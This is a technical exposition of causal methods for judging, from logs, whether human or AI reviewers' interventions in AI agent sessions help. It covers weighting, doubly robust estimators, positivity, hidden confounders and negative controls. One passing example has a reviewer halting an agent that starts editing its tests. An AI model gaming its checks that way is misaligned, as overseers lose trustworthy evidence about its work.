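The choice of method can reverse a finding in data from real patients. Zidovudine was an early HIV drug, and the factors that predicted a patient's prognosis also predicted who started treatment. In Sterne's slides, *Estimating the causal effect of HAART in the Swiss HIV cohort study*, patients on the drug died at 3.6 times the rate of other patients. Standard adjustment for immune-cell counts at the start of the study and other characteristics reduced the ratio to 2.3, which would still have led an analyst to conclude that the drug increased deaths.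 A marginal structural model, which uses inverse probability weights, reduced it to 0.7, with a confidence interval of 0.6 to 1.0, so the drug probably reduced deaths.

A marginal structural model also helps when few sessions follow any one policy exactly. Richardson and Rotnitzky give the example of choosing the immune-cell count at which doctors should start HIV treatment. There are hundreds of possible thresholds, and few patients' treatment matches any particular one, so the analyst assumes that the average outcome varies smoothly with the threshold and fits one curve across all the thresholds. A shop could do the same to choose the refund amount above which a person should review the refund.

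Weights can also handle some missing outcomes. *Causal Inference* treats the loss of a subject before the outcome as another time-varying treatment, and the analyst then estimates what would have happened if no subjects had been lost. If users abandon 40% of flagged sessions and 10% of unflagged ones, the remaining flagged sessions get an extra weight of 1/0.6 and the remaining unflagged ones get 1/0.9. This requires a record of the abandoned sessions up to the point where users gave up, and the record must capture why they gave up.

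### Doubly robust estimation

The g-formula fails if the outcome predictions are wrong, and weighting fails if the propensities are wrong. A doubly robust estimator uses both the predictions and the propensities but needs only one of them to be right, which Bang and Robins describe as giving the analyst two chances instead of one.

Jiang and Li (2015), in *Doubly Robust Off-policy Value Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning*, give the clearest version for sequences of decisions. When the only outcome comes at the end of the session, it works as follows. Let Q̂ₜ(h, a) be the predicted outcome after history h and decision a if the policy governs all later steps, and let V̂ₜ(h) be the same prediction when the decision at step t is also the policy's. Let p̂ₜ be the estimated probability that the reviewer makes the policy's decision, and let ρₜ be 1/p̂ₜ if she did so and 0 if she didn't. Each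 session then gets a score, computed from the last step to the first:

Dₜ = V̂ₜ(Hₜ) + ρₜ × [Dₜ₊₁ − Q̂ₜ(Hₜ, Aₜ)].

At the last step, Dₜ₊₁ is the actual outcome Y. The estimate of the policy value is the average of D₁ over all sessions. The analyst starts with a prediction and then corrects it using its weighted error.

The proof that one correct part is enough takes a few lines. Let Qₜ, Vₜ and pₜ be the true versions of the three estimated quantities, and treat the estimates as fixed. Suppose the score from the next step is right on average, meaning that the average of Dₜ₊₁ given Hₜ and Aₜ is Qₜ(Hₜ, Aₜ). This holds at the last step, where Dₜ₊₁ is just Y. The correction is nonzero only when the reviewer made the policy's decision, which happens with probability pₜ, and in those cases Dₜ₊₁ averages Vₜ. So

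E[Dₜ | Hₜ] = V̂ₜ + (pₜ / p̂ₜ) × (Vₜ − V̂ₜ),

and after subtracting Vₜ from both sides,

E[Dₜ | Hₜ] − Vₜ = (1 − pₜ / p̂ₜ) × (V̂ₜ − Vₜ).

The error is the product of two factors, one of which is zero if the propensity is right and the other if the prediction is right. In either case the score at step t is right on average, so the same argument applies to each earlier step, back to the start of the session. The proof shows only that the average score equals the g-formula, which equals the policy's value if sequential ignorability holds but may not otherwise.

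To see the correction at work, suppose a lazy analyst of the coding agent predicts a 70% chance of success for every session, regardless of flags and interventions, but has the right propensities. Estimating the value of never intervening gives these scores:

| Sessions | Number | Score of each | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untouched, flagged, succeeded | 200 | 3.70 | 740 |
| Untouched, flagged, failed | 300 | −6.30 | −1,890 |
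| Untouched, unflagged, succeeded | 1,800 | 1.45 | 2,610 |
| Untouched, unflagged, failed | 200 | −1.05 | −210 |
| All others | 7,500 | 0.70 | 5,250 |
| Total | 10,000 | | 6,500 |

The average is 65%, so the weights have fully corrected a prediction that was wrong for every session. The individual scores make no sense as probabilities, but only their average is meaningful.

The doubly robust estimate is also correct when only the weights are wrong. Suppose the analyst predicts success correctly but believes that reviewers correct half of all code, flagged or not. Every untouched session then gets a weight of 4, and weighting alone gives 80%, the same as the raw success rate. The doubly robust estimate stays at 65%, because the errors of correct predictions average zero under any weights. If the analyst makes both mistakes, the doubly robust estimate is 80%, no better than weighting alone.

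Simulations by Bang and Robins show the same pattern. They generated 1,000 datasets of 500 subjects each, with a true treatment effect of 2. The doubly robust estimator was off by less than 0.1 on average when either the propensity model or the outcome model was right. When both were wrong, it was too high by 0.92. Weighting with the wrong propensities was too high by 0.86, and regression with the wrong outcome model was too low by 1.56. Kang and Schafer (2007) demonstrated that, at least in some settings, "two wrong models are not better than one".

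This matters because in practice every model is somewhat wrong. Bang and Robins reply that the bias is still small if either model is nearly right, and the proof supports them because it multiplies the two models' errors together. At a single step, if the predictions are off by 5 points and the propensities by 10%, the estimate is off by only about half a point. Over many steps, there are more such errors to add up. The prediction for an early step also depends on a regression on the predictions for later steps, so a bad model near the end of the session tends to make the earlier predictions worse too.

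Doubly robust estimates are also often more precise. With the true propensities, the standard error of the 65% estimate is 1.6 points under plain weighting, 1.3 points with the flat 70% prediction and 1.2 points with correct predictions. Jiang and Li's doubly robust estimator also usually beat weighting in Mountain Car, a standard test problem about driving an underpowered car up a hill, even when it used a constant guess instead of a fitted prediction.

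They also proved a limit on how precise any unbiased estimator can be when the next event may depend on the whole history. For the policy of never intervening, that limit is the same 1.2 points. More than 80% of the corresponding variance comes from the 500 untouched flagged sessions, because each has a weight of 10 and an uncertain outcome. To reduce that variance, the company would need more sessions in which reviewers left flagged code alone, because better modelling won't help.

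### Cross-fitting, targeting and structural nested models

Machine-learning models can fit a log so closely that they reproduce its random noise. Their errors on that log then shrink towards zero, and so does the correction that the doubly robust estimator relies on. Cross-fitting avoids this. The analyst divides the sessions into groups, fits the models on all but one group, computes scores for the group left out, and repeats until every session has a score. Sawarni and colleagues use five groups and keep all steps of a session in the same group because those steps share one outcome. For the same reason, standard errors should be calculated from the variation between sessions, not between steps.

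With cross-fitting, the models can learn quite slowly. It is enough for the errors in both the predictions and the weights to shrink faster than one over the fourth root of the number of sessions (Uehara, Shi and Kallus, *A Review of Off-Policy Evaluation in Reinforcement Learning*, 2022; later published in Statistical Science, 2026). At exactly that rate, halving an error takes 16 times as many sessions, compared with four times as many for a simple average.

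Targeted maximum likelihood corrects the predictions themselves instead of adding a correction afterwards. The analyst works backwards from the last step, adjusting the fitted predictions at each step until their weighted errors sum to zero. This adjustment changes the lazy analyst's flat 70% to 65%, the level at which the errors in flagged and unflagged sessions cancel. Bang and Robins get a similar result by adding the inverse of the propensity as an extra variable in the outcome regression. For yes-or-no outcomes, adjusting on the logistic scale also keeps every prediction between 0 and 100%, while a plain doubly robust estimate can fall outside that range in a small sample.

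Structural nested models describe only the blips, the effects of single interventions. The fitting method, g-estimation, removes these effects one at a time, starting from the end of the session. In the coding example, a correction adds 20 points in flagged sessions and nothing in unflagged ones, so the analyst subtracts 0.2 from the outcome of every flagged session with corrected code. Sessions with edited plans then average 80% and those with unedited plans average 65%, so the blip of a plan edit is 15 points. The analyst subtracts 0.15 from every session with an edited plan, which leaves an average of 65% over all sessions. This is the value of never intervening.

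In practice, the analyst doesn't know the 20 points in advance. G-estimation finds the number that, once subtracted, makes the remaining outcome unrelated to the reviewer's decision among sessions with the same history.

This calculation used all 10,000 sessions, not only the 2,500 untouched ones, and it needed no large weights. However, it assumes a form for the blips, for example that a correction adds the same amount at step 5 as at step 40, and the estimates can be wrong if that assumption is wrong. A model that allows for a zero effect is still correct when interventions do nothing, which avoids the null paradox.

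Some evidence suggests that structural nested models work for agents. Sawarni and colleagues used the same 2,280 sessions of a customer-service agent to estimate the gain from each of nine review policies, then ran each policy in 456 new sessions. For eight of the nine, the gain measured in the new sessions fell within the model's confidence interval. However, the reviewer was another AI model and the researchers had assigned reviews at random, so the study tested the structural nested model's form but not its use on ordinary logs.

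### Positivity and long sessions

All these estimators need positivity, meaning that reviewers in the logged sessions must have had some chance of making every decision the policy would make. If reviewers had corrected the code in every flagged session, the log would contain no examples of how flagged sessions end when left alone. Weighting would at least make the problem visible, since no uncorrected session would have a flag. A regression would still produce an estimate by extrapolating from other sessions, with no warning that it had done so.

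Company rules often cause such gaps. If every refund over $500 requires a person to approve or change it, the log can still show what happens when the person approves. But if a rule blocks every refund to a certain country, no amount of data from that shop will show what happens when those refunds go through. The analyst has to leave those cases out and say so.

Long sessions are a problem even without such rules, because the probability that a session matches a given policy shrinks with every step. If reviewers intervene at 5% of steps, independently each time, the chance that a 50-step session has no intervention is 0.95⁵⁰, or 7.7%. Out of 10,000 sessions, about 770 remain for estimating the value of never intervening. A policy that intervenes only at step 20 matches about 40. Always intervening would match none in any log that a company could collect. Logs of light supervision can therefore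 support estimates for lighter supervision, but they are of very little use for estimating the effects of heavy supervision.

The weights usually vary across the 770 sessions, which would still be a reasonable sample if the weights were equal. Suppose half the sessions are routine, with interventions at 1% of steps, and half are troubled, with interventions at 9%. The average is still 5%. About 3,000 routine sessions are untouched, each with a weight of 1.7. Only about 45 troubled sessions are untouched, each with a weight of 112, so those 45 have to represent half of the agent's work.

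The effective sample size expresses this loss in one number:

effective sample size = (sum of the weights)² / (sum of the squared weights).

The effective sample size is roughly the number of equally weighted sessions that would give the same precision. It is 1,600 for the coding agent's 2,500 untouched sessions, but only about 177 for the roughly 3,070 untouched sessions in the routine-and-troubled log. An analyst should report it next to any weighted estimate, because the raw number of sessions can be a very poor guide to precision.

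Analysts often truncate, or cap, large weights. Uehara and colleagues list truncation among the standard remedies, along with dividing by the sum of the weights instead of the number of sessions. Truncation makes estimates more stable but biases them. If the analyst of the coding agent caps the weights at 5, the estimate for never intervening falls to 55% when she divides by 10,000 and rises to 73% when she divides by the sum of the weights. The effective sample size rises from 1,600 to 2,250, so the estimate looks more reliable even though the cap has moved it 8 to 10 points from the truth. This happens because the sessions the cap discounts are flagged ones that reviewers left alone, which they seldom did. Showing the results for several caps is useful, and if they differ much, the log probably can't answer the question.

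Asking an easier question often helps more. An analyst could evaluate a policy that halves the chance of intervention at every step, from 5% to 2.5%, instead of one that removes interventions altogether. Over 50 steps, this raises the effective sample size from about 770 to about 5,200. This smaller change may also be closer to what a company would do. Jiang and Li similarly mix the new policy with the old one in their experiments, which makes evaluation easier but limits how different the new policy can be.

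The analyst can also consider a policy that changes reviewers' behavior at fewer steps. If only three of the 50 steps in a session involve payments, the analyst can ask what would happen if reviewers never intervened at those three and behaved as usual elsewhere. With the same 5% intervention rate, 86% of sessions already follow that policy.

Researchers in robotics and games often avoid the problem by assuming that the current state makes the past irrelevant. For example, if the positions of all the pieces on a board are known, it doesn't matter how they got there. Uehara and colleagues show that the smallest achievable error then grows only polynomially with the number of steps, whereas without the assumption it generally grows exponentially. The assumption is hard to defend for language-model agents, because what an agent writes next can depend on anything earlier in the text. Defining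 the state as the whole text would make the assumption true, but Uehara and colleagues show that the exponential growth then returns.

### Text histories as adjustment variables

In the coding example, the logged history was one edit and one flag. A real history can be 100 pages of messages, tool calls and error output, and no two sessions have the same history. The analyst has to compress each history into a manageable set of variables before fitting any model. Compression can drop a confounder, which creates the same problem as never logging it.

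Sawarni and colleagues choose features by hand, including the proposed tool, earlier failures, earlier interventions and progress on the task. A poor choice of features couldn't create confounding in their study, because they selected steps for review at random. With ordinary logs, the features also have to account for the reviewers' reasons for intervening.

When a language model summarises each history, it is safer to select features twice, once for predicting the outcome and once for predicting the reviewer's decision, and to keep everything on either list. A summary that keeps only the best predictors of success can drop features that influenced the reviewers. Suppose the agent has apologised twice in half of all sessions, and those sessions succeed 5 percentage points less often than the rest. The summary might leave out such a weak predictor. But if reviewers intervene in 80% of the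 sessions with two apologies and 20% of the others, leaving it out makes interventions look 3 points worse than they are, which is enough to hide a real benefit of 3 points.

However, adjusting for a feature that affects only the decision, such as whether the reviewer has just started her shift, removes no bias and makes the weights more extreme. The analyst can leave it out, but only with good reason to think that it has no connection to the outcome except through the decision. If the night shift also gets the harder tasks, the analyst has to keep the feature, unless other features already capture the difficulty.

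The reviewer's screen is a good place to start when choosing features to adjust for. If it showed the last message and the proposed command, features of those two items probably matter more than anything much earlier in the history. Interviews with reviewers can supply more candidates. If a reviewer says "I stop it when it starts editing the tests", a language model can mark in every session whether that had happened. Someone should check a sample of these marks by hand, because adjusting for a feature that is often marked wrong removes only part of the confounding.

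The summary must also cover only what happened before the reviewer's decision. If a language model reads the whole session and rates the task's difficulty, its rating will partly reflect the intervention and the outcome. Adjusting for such a rating can remove a real effect, as adjusting for the error flag removed the effect of editing plans. The feedback that a reviewer types when she rejects an action must be left out too, because it exists only in sessions where she intervened. The analyst therefore has to write a separate summary for each step, using only the history up to that step's decision.

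An analyst can test a summary by training a second model on the full text up to the decision and checking whether it predicts the reviewer's choice better than the summary does. If it does, the summary has lost something that influenced the reviewer, and the analyst can look for it and check whether it also predicts the outcome. A summary that passes has kept the information in the text that predicts the reviewer's choice, but the test can't detect signals that were never in the text.

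Keeping everything is not a solution, because numerical representations of text often have hundreds or thousands of dimensions. Uehara and colleagues note that models learn more slowly as the number of dimensions grows, possibly too slowly for the guarantee that comes with cross-fitting to hold. Richardson and Rotnitzky report that Robins had the same concern about doubly robust methods with many continuous confounders. A few dozen features that reviewers recognise as their reasons may well work better than a long vector that nobody can interpret.

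Bang and Robins recommend comparing the regression, weighted and doubly robust estimates, since a large disagreement means at least one model is wrong. Agreement is weaker evidence that the models are right, because they can share an error. For example, if the analyst of the coding agent leaves the error flag out of the summary, all three methods give the same estimates of the success rate, 80% with no intervention and 75% with both.

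## Whether sequential ignorability holds when reviewers see more than the log

An analyst who leaves the error flag out of a summary can add it back from the log, but she can't do the same for the call from the warehouse, which was never logged. Whether the standard estimators work on an ordinary intervention log depends on how often reviewers act on unlogged information like this, and on whether that information also predicts how sessions end.

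### The assumption applied to one refund

Let Oₜ be everything that could still happen from step t onward under every possible sequence of decisions, including the agent's later messages and the final outcome. Sequential ignorability requires that at every reviewable step

Oₜ ⊥ Aₜ | Hₜ,

where ⊥ means "is independent of". Put as a probability, the chance of an intervention must stay the same when we also learn how the session would turn out:

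P(Aₜ = 1 | Hₜ, Oₜ) = P(Aₜ = 1 | Hₜ).

Refund requests can have identical logs up to the pause, with the same order, policy and parcel scan, even though in some of them the box is empty and approval would cost the shop money. Sequential ignorability implies that reviewers reject the empty-box refunds no more often than the others, but the shop employs reviewers to reject them more often. The assumption can hold only if reviewers identify bad refunds from the log alone, so that their choices among refunds with identical logs are as good as random.

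*Monte Carlo Sensitivity Analysis for Unmeasured Confounding in Dynamic Treatment Regimes* (Rose, Moodie and Shortreed, 2022) states the assumption in almost this form for medical treatment and points out that no data can verify it. *Off-policy Policy Evaluation For Sequential Decisions Under Unobserved Confounding* (Namkoong, Keramati and colleagues, 2019) calls it "almost always violated" when the rule behind the logged decisions is unknown. One reason it gives is that doctors act on how patients look and what they say, and little of that reaches the medical record.

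*Discretion in the Loop* (Schechtman, Brandon and colleagues, 2025) includes a causal diagram for college advisers who decide how to help students. The same diagram shows what goes wrong in the refund case if its four variables are the logged history H, the unrecorded signal U, the reviewer's decision A and the outcome Y.

| Arrow | In the refund session |
|---|---|
| H → A | The reviewer reads the order and the proposed refund |
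| H → Y | An expensive order means a larger possible loss |
| A → Y | A rejection stops the payment |
| U → A | The call from the warehouse makes her reject |
| U → Y | The box is empty, so a payment would be a loss |

The analyst wants to estimate the effect of A on Y. If U affects both A and Y, it also connects them, and adjusting for H doesn't remove that connection. *Transportable Offline Reinforcement Learning in Presence of Unmeasured Confounding* (Liao, Ren and Yang, 2026) gives the example of a driver who brakes because of bad road conditions that the car doesn't record. Those conditions also cause accidents, so in the car's data, braking can appear to cause accidents.

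The diagram repeats at every step of a multi-step session, and a single signal can affect several decisions because the reviewer remembers it. In some settings, sequential ignorability fails at only one step. Namkoong and colleagues describe experts who use private information to make a first decision, and staff who then follow a standard protocol based on recorded measurements. A company might work the same way if a senior reviewer decides which cases the agent may handle and clerks then apply a checklist. The clerks' decisions would satisfy the assumption even though the senior reviewer's would not.

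### How a gain becomes a loss in the log

In the hidden-warning example, reviewers intervene mostly at steps with a warning that the log does not record. The logged success rate is 58% where they intervened and 68% where they did not, and the log contains nothing the analyst could adjust for. She concludes that intervening at every flagged step would lower the success rate by 10 points compared with never intervening, when it would actually raise it by 20.

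The 10-point loss combines a real benefit with a larger difference between the two groups of sessions. Reviewers raised success by 26 points in the sessions where they intervened. Without intervention, those sessions would have succeeded 32% of the time, compared with 68% for the sessions reviewers left alone, a gap of 36 points. Only the sum, 26 − 36 = −10, is visible in the log.

Collecting more sessions makes the error harder to notice, because the confidence interval narrows around the wrong value. With 10,000 sessions, the 95% interval for the effect runs from about −12 to −8 points. A shop that believed this estimate would stop paying for review and expect its success rate to rise from 63% to 68%, but the rate would fall to 50%.

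The same analysis also implies that the reviewers' choice of steps adds no value. It predicts that intervening at a random half of the flagged steps would give 63%, the average of 58% and 68%, which is what current practice achieves. Sequential ignorability guarantees this result here because it treats choices among identical histories as random. An analyst therefore can't assume sequential ignorability to test whether reviewers contribute private knowledge.

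Hidden signals can also make a decision look better than it is. Gao and Yin (2023), in *Confounding-Robust Deferral Policy Learning*, construct a case with two treatments, each of which suits half of the customers. Staff can often tell which half a customer belongs to, perhaps from the emotion in her voice on the phone, but the company's computer system doesn't record it. The staff's choices produce an average benefit of 1.2 per customer, while giving everyone the first treatment would produce 1.0. But the logged customers who got the first treatment gained 1.6 on average, because staff gave it mostly to those it suited. An analyst who trusted the log would replace the staff with a fixed rule and make customers worse off.

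An estimate from the log can be too low or too high. It will tend to understate the benefit of interventions if reviewers mostly step in when a session is failing, but it can overstate what interventions would do elsewhere if reviewers mostly step in when they know the answer.

### Why double robustness does not help

Doubly robust estimators do not protect against an unmeasured confounder. They need only one of two models to be right, the outcome model or the propensity model, but omitting the confounder makes both wrong, as Rose and colleagues note about their own doubly robust method.

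In the hidden-warning example, both models fit the log perfectly. Reviewers intervened at half of the flagged steps, so the propensity estimated from the log is 50% and each session gets a weight of 2. But the true propensities are 80% with a warning and 20% without.

| Sessions, out of 1,000 | Number | Successes | Weight from the log | Weight if the log held warnings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warning, intervention | 400 | 200 | 2 | 1.25 |
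| No warning, intervention | 100 | 90 | 2 | 5 |
| Warning, no intervention | 100 | 20 | 2 | 5 |
| No warning, no intervention | 400 | 320 | 2 | 1.25 |

With the weights from the log, the sessions with an intervention add up to 580 weighted successes and those without to 680, which gives success rates of 58% and 68% again. With the correct weights, the totals are 700 and 500, which gives the true rates of 70% and 50%. The estimator is the same in both cases, and the analyst could have computed the correct weights if the log had one more column.

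The outcome predictions, 58% and 68%, are also exactly right for the sessions in which reviewers made each decision, but they are wrong for how all sessions would end under one decision. Because the predictions already match the log, the doubly robust correction averages zero. Comparing the regression, weighted and doubly robust estimates would not reveal this error, because all three equal −10 percentage points.

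### Signals that do no harm

Many unrecorded signals do not confound the estimate. A signal does so only if it affects the reviewer's decision and also predicts the outcome after the analyst adjusts for the logged history.

| Unrecorded signal | Moves the decision | Predicts the outcome, given the log | Confounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| The length of the reviewer's queue | Yes | No | No |
| A bank outage nobody has told her about | No | Yes | No |
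| A colleague's remark about the parcel's weight, which the carrier's scan also shows | Yes | No | No |
| The call about the empty box | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Signals like the queue are useful because positivity requires reviewers to sometimes make different decisions after identical histories, so something outside the history has to vary. Sequential ignorability is more plausible if that variation comes from the queue than if it comes from the warehouse.

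However, workload is harmless only if it has no effect on the outcome except through whether reviewers intervene. It becomes a confounder if it also changes the quality of the intervention, which is easy to miss. Suppose half of the flagged steps fall in quiet hours, when reviewers intervene 80% of the time and raise the success rate by 20 percentage points. In busy hours they intervene 20% of the time and, because they rush, raise it by only 5 points. Sessions are equally difficult in both periods. The log then shows a benefit of 0.8 × 20 + 0.2 × 5 = 17 points. That is the correct average for the interventions reviewers made, but the average over all flagged steps is 12.5 points.

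An agent may misread an order number early on, and some pattern inside the model may reflect the mistake before any text does. The reviewer cannot see this internal state, which affects the outcome but can influence her only through something she notices, such as an odd search query. If the query is in the log and the analyst adjusts for it, the internal state does not confound the estimate, unless the reviewer also reacted to something the log omits, such as a long pause before the agent's reply. The analyst therefore needs to know only what information about the agent reached the reviewer and affected the reviewer's actions.

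### Automated reviewers

Some companies use another AI model to review an agent's actions. If that model reads only the logged text, its decision can depend only on that text and on chance, so sequential ignorability holds by design. The analyst can also calculate the reviewing model's propensities by running it again on the stored text, if the company has kept the same version and settings.

Positivity is then more likely to be the problem. If the reviewing model blocks every refund with a risk score above 70, the log contains no approved refunds above that score, just as it would under a fixed company rule. A reviewing model that samples its answers at random may block some refunds and approve others with the same history, which would let the analyst compare their outcomes.

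The log also has to record the inputs as they were when the decision was made. Namkoong and colleagues note that even automated decisions at technology companies can depend on features that nobody logs. A reviewing model might look up a customer's fraud score in a database that changes every night. If the log doesn't store the score, it is an unrecorded signal, just like a phone call. If a person can override the model, the overridden decisions can again depend on information the log lacks.

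### Why the reviewer's correction cannot fill the gap

When a reviewer rejects a refund, she often types a reason, such as "warehouse says the box was empty". Adjusting for this text creates a new bias because it exists only for sessions with an intervention, even though it seems to supply the information the log lacked.

Suppose reviewers in the hidden-warning example always mention a warning when they have one and intervene. Out of 1,000 flagged steps, 400 have text mentioning a warning. Reviewers intervened at all 400, so the analyst has no untreated sessions to compare them with. Among the other 600, the 100 with an intervention had no warning and succeeded 90% of the time. The 500 without an intervention succeeded 68% of the time, and they include 100 where the reviewer knew of a warning and did nothing. The adjusted comparison therefore gives an estimated benefit of 22 percentage points.

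This is close to the true average of 20 points only by coincidence. The true average effect in those 600 sessions is about 13 points. Adjusting for the text has replaced a bias against interventions with a bias in their favour. If interventions had no effect, the raw comparison would show a loss of 36 points, and the adjusted comparison would show a gain of 12 (80% against 68%).

The analyst can still include a correction's text in the history for later decisions in the same session, since by then it is in the log. But the signal remains hidden in sessions where nobody intervened earlier. Correction texts are more useful for identifying the kinds of signal that reviewers rely on and that could be missing from the log.

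### What poor prediction of interventions means

If reviewers acted only on the log, a good enough model should predict much of their behaviour from it. Guo and colleagues provide a test with CowCorpus, their dataset of 400 web sessions. They gave language models the record up to each step, including a screenshot, the page's structure and the agent's proposed action, and asked whether the user would intervene.

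The researchers scored the models with F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines precision (the share of predicted interventions that happened) with recall (the share of actual interventions that the model predicted). In the main comparison, a version of Google's Gemma model trained on the dataset had the best F1 for interventions, 0.30. Predicting an intervention at every step scores 0.26. Gemini 2.5 Pro reached 0.32 when the researchers gave it two examples and let it reason first.

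The test set had 251 steps, 37 of them with an intervention. The trained Gemma model correctly predicted 8 of the 37 interventions and raised 8 false alarms. Its accuracy was 85.3%, the same as a model that never predicts an intervention.

This poor performance has several possible explanations. The researchers had only 1,247 steps for training, and the commercial models they tested date from 2025 or earlier, so a newer model with more data might do better. Guo and colleagues also found four styles of supervision, from users who never intervened to users who took over late and kept control. A user's style might affect when she intervenes without predicting the outcome. It would then make interventions hard to predict without biasing the estimated effect.

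In some cases, an analyst should hope that a model fails to predict who gets the treatment. In a well-run randomised trial, nothing recorded beforehand predicts this. The c-statistic, a common measure of prediction, is the chance that a model gives a higher probability of treatment to a random treated case than to a random untreated one. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and *Propensity score to detect baseline imbalance in cluster randomized trials* explains that the c-statistic is close to 0.5 when the groups are balanced.

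Predicting reviewers' decisions from the log can't show whether sequential ignorability holds. A second shop could have reviewers who toss a coin at every flagged step to decide whether to intervene. If their interventions lower success from 68% to 58%, the estimate of −10 points is correct for that shop. Yet its log is indistinguishable from the log in the hidden-warning example, and in both shops the best possible model of the reviewers predicts a 50% chance of intervention at every flagged step.

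A model that predicts treatment well may still omit an important confounder. *Balance diagnostics for comparing the distribution of baseline covariates between treatment groups* cites two studies in which the c-statistic did not indicate whether the model had omitted one. According to *Machine learning for improving high-dimensional proxy confounder adjustment in healthcare database studies*, a c-statistic very close to 1 may be a sign that positivity fails, because treatment is then almost certain in some cases and almost impossible in others.

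The users' explanations in CowCorpus are therefore better evidence of confounding than the F1 score. A user who stops an agent from buying the wrong toothpaste is acting on a preference that isn't in the log, and that preference also determines whether she would have been happy with the purchase.

### Outcomes that the intervention cannot affect

The two shops produce the same log, so no test that uses only the logged decisions and outcomes can tell them apart. Schechtman and colleagues prove a general version of this by constructing two causal models that generate identical data, one in which a person uses private information to choose helpful actions and one in which she does not.

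One option is a negative control outcome, which the intervention cannot affect but the suspected hidden signal would predict. *How to compare instrumental variable and conventional regression analyses using negative controls* describes two kinds: outcomes for which an effect is implausible, and events recorded before the treatment. For refunds, the contents of the returned box would work, because the reviewer's decision cannot change what the customer put in it.

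Suppose the warehouse opens every box and finds that 60% are empty where the reviewer had a warning and 10% where she had none. Then 50% of boxes are empty among the refunds where she intervened (0.8 × 60% + 0.2 × 10%), and 20% among those where she didn't. In the shop with the coin, it would be 35% in both groups. Interventions cannot change whether a box is empty, so a 30-point difference between the groups is strong evidence that reviewers had information the log lacks.

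The negative control has to depend on the same hidden information that reviewers act on. *Negative controls and how to use them*, a guidance paper, advises researchers to first list the unmeasured confounders they are worried about and to specify in advance which direction of bias they expect. Box contents would reveal whether reviewers knew about dishonest customers, but not whether a reviewer had heard that the payment system was failing. The control also has to vary enough, because if only one box in a thousand is empty, even a large difference between the groups could be due to chance.

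*Negative controls* warns that the result can mislead in both directions. Measurement error and missing data can create a difference even when the effect of interest has no confounding. If warehouse staff inspect boxes more carefully after a rejection, for example, they will find more missing parts in those boxes whatever the reviewers knew. Two biases can also cancel out and hide real confounding. A difference of 30 points in empty boxes does not mean that the estimated effect should be corrected by 30 points.

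### A test for private information

Alur, Laine and colleagues (2023), in *Auditing for Human Expertise*, developed a formal test of whether experts use information that a dataset lacks. It asks whether an expert's prediction and the actual outcome are independent, given the recorded features. The test works like this:

1. Find pairs of cases with identical, or nearly identical, features.
2. Count the expert's errors in the real data.
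3. In each pair, swap the two predictions with probability one half, and count the errors again.
4. Repeat many times. If the real predictions nearly always make fewer errors than the swapped ones, the expert was using something that the features don't contain.

They applied it to 3,617 emergency patients with bleeding in the gut, to test whether doctors' decisions to admit patients reflected information beyond the nine patient characteristics used in a standard risk score. Among 1,000 pairs of patients with identical characteristics, swapping the two admission decisions would have added errors in 42 pairs and removed them in 2, a split that chance would almost never produce.

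The doctors' admission decisions matched what patients turned out to need 55% of the time, while a simple cut-off on the risk score would have matched 79% of the time. The doctors admitted most patients as a precaution, but they still knew things the score left out. The hospital data therefore show that a company can't conclude its reviewers have no private information just because software predicts agent failures better than they do.

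Alur and colleagues state that their test does not cover decisions that affect the outcome, and a reviewer's intervention is meant to affect it. In the hidden-warning example, the test would detect a relation between decisions and outcomes at identical histories, since 58% differs from 68%. It would also detect one at the shop with the coin, where reviewers have no private information. The test only shows that the estimated effect isn't zero when it is applied to the session's own outcome. An analyst could instead apply it to a negative control, such as the contents of the box, where a positive result would point to private information.

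Schechtman and colleagues adapted the test to actions and ran it on records of 3,507 meetings between advisers and 424 students at Georgia State University. A positive result means that the action affected the outcome, that advisers used information outside the data, or both. Five of the 20 kinds of intervention gave a positive result. Three of those five, including telling a student to correct her schedule, were associated with lower grades.

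Yet in a randomised trial, these advisers' programme had raised average grades at Georgia State by 0.16 points after four years, though that was the only one of eleven institutions with a significant benefit. The trial tested the whole programme, so some individual actions may still have done harm. But the advisers wrote in their notes about money problems and personal circumstances that the university's data did not contain, which supports the explanation that they directed help to students in difficulty.

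The positive associations are also open to doubt. Students whose adviser recommended a schedule were more likely to return the next term, but students who plan to return are also the ones who ask about schedules. Something similar could happen with users of an AI travel agent. A person who corrects the agent's choice of hotel probably intends to book, while someone who has lost interest leaves the mistake uncorrected and never books.

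A negative result is also ambiguous, because the benefit of an intervention can cancel the disadvantage of the sessions that receive it. If interventions in the hidden-warning example raised success at warned steps from 50% to 62.5%, the log would show a 68% success rate both with and without intervention. Schechtman and colleagues assume that exact cancellation does not occur and call it rare. Approximate cancellation may be less rare with reviewers. If a reviewer's job is to bring failing sessions back to normal and she is good at it, the sessions she intervenes in will succeed about as often as the others.

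The test also requires pairs of cases with nearly identical features, and Alur and colleagues say that it scales poorly when there are many features. Matching patients on nine characteristics is manageable, but the analyst would have to match long agent sessions on summaries. A positive result could then simply mean that the summaries left out something in the log.

### How rich logs fared against randomised advertising experiments

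*Close Enough?* (Gordon, Moakler and Zettelmeyer, 2022) tests whether a sufficiently detailed log makes the remaining confounding small, using 663 large advertising experiments on Facebook. In each experiment, Facebook withheld an advertiser's ads from a randomly chosen group of users. The researchers used this group to measure the true effect, then set it aside and tried to recover the same effect by comparing users who had seen the ads with eligible users who had not.

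The researchers had more than 5,000 features about users and campaigns, including past purchases and Facebook's own predictions of how each user would respond. They used two methods: double machine learning, which is a doubly robust method with cross-fitting, and a method that grouped users with similar propensities. They reported results as lift, the percentage by which an ad raises the rate of some action among the people who see it.

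| Typical action | Median lift, randomised | Median lift, double machine learning | Median lift, grouping by propensity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Viewing a page | 29% | 83% | 173% |
| Adding an item to a cart | 18% | 58% | 176% |
| Buying | 5% | 24% | 64% |

About three-quarters of the estimates from double machine learning differed significantly from the randomised result. The adjusted estimates were closer to the truth than the raw comparison in roughly four cases out of five, but seldom close enough to rely on. *A Comparison of Approaches to Advertising Measurement* (Gordon, Zettelmeyer and Bhargava, 2023), an earlier study of 15 Facebook experiments, found much the same. In half of the experiments, the estimates were off by a factor of three whichever method the researchers used.

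Gordon, Moakler and Zettelmeyer think this is more of a "data problem" than a "model problem". Software chose who saw each ad by running an auction whenever a space became available. The auction used details about the user and the competing bids at that moment, which platforms typically don't keep. The decisions were fully automated and the log was far richer than most companies', but it still lacked the information used to make them.

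Advertising effects are small, so a moderate bias can hide them, while a reviewer who prevents a disaster may have an effect large enough to detect despite some bias. But Facebook could in principle have stored everything its auctions used, whereas no log setting will capture a phone call that informs a reviewer's decision.

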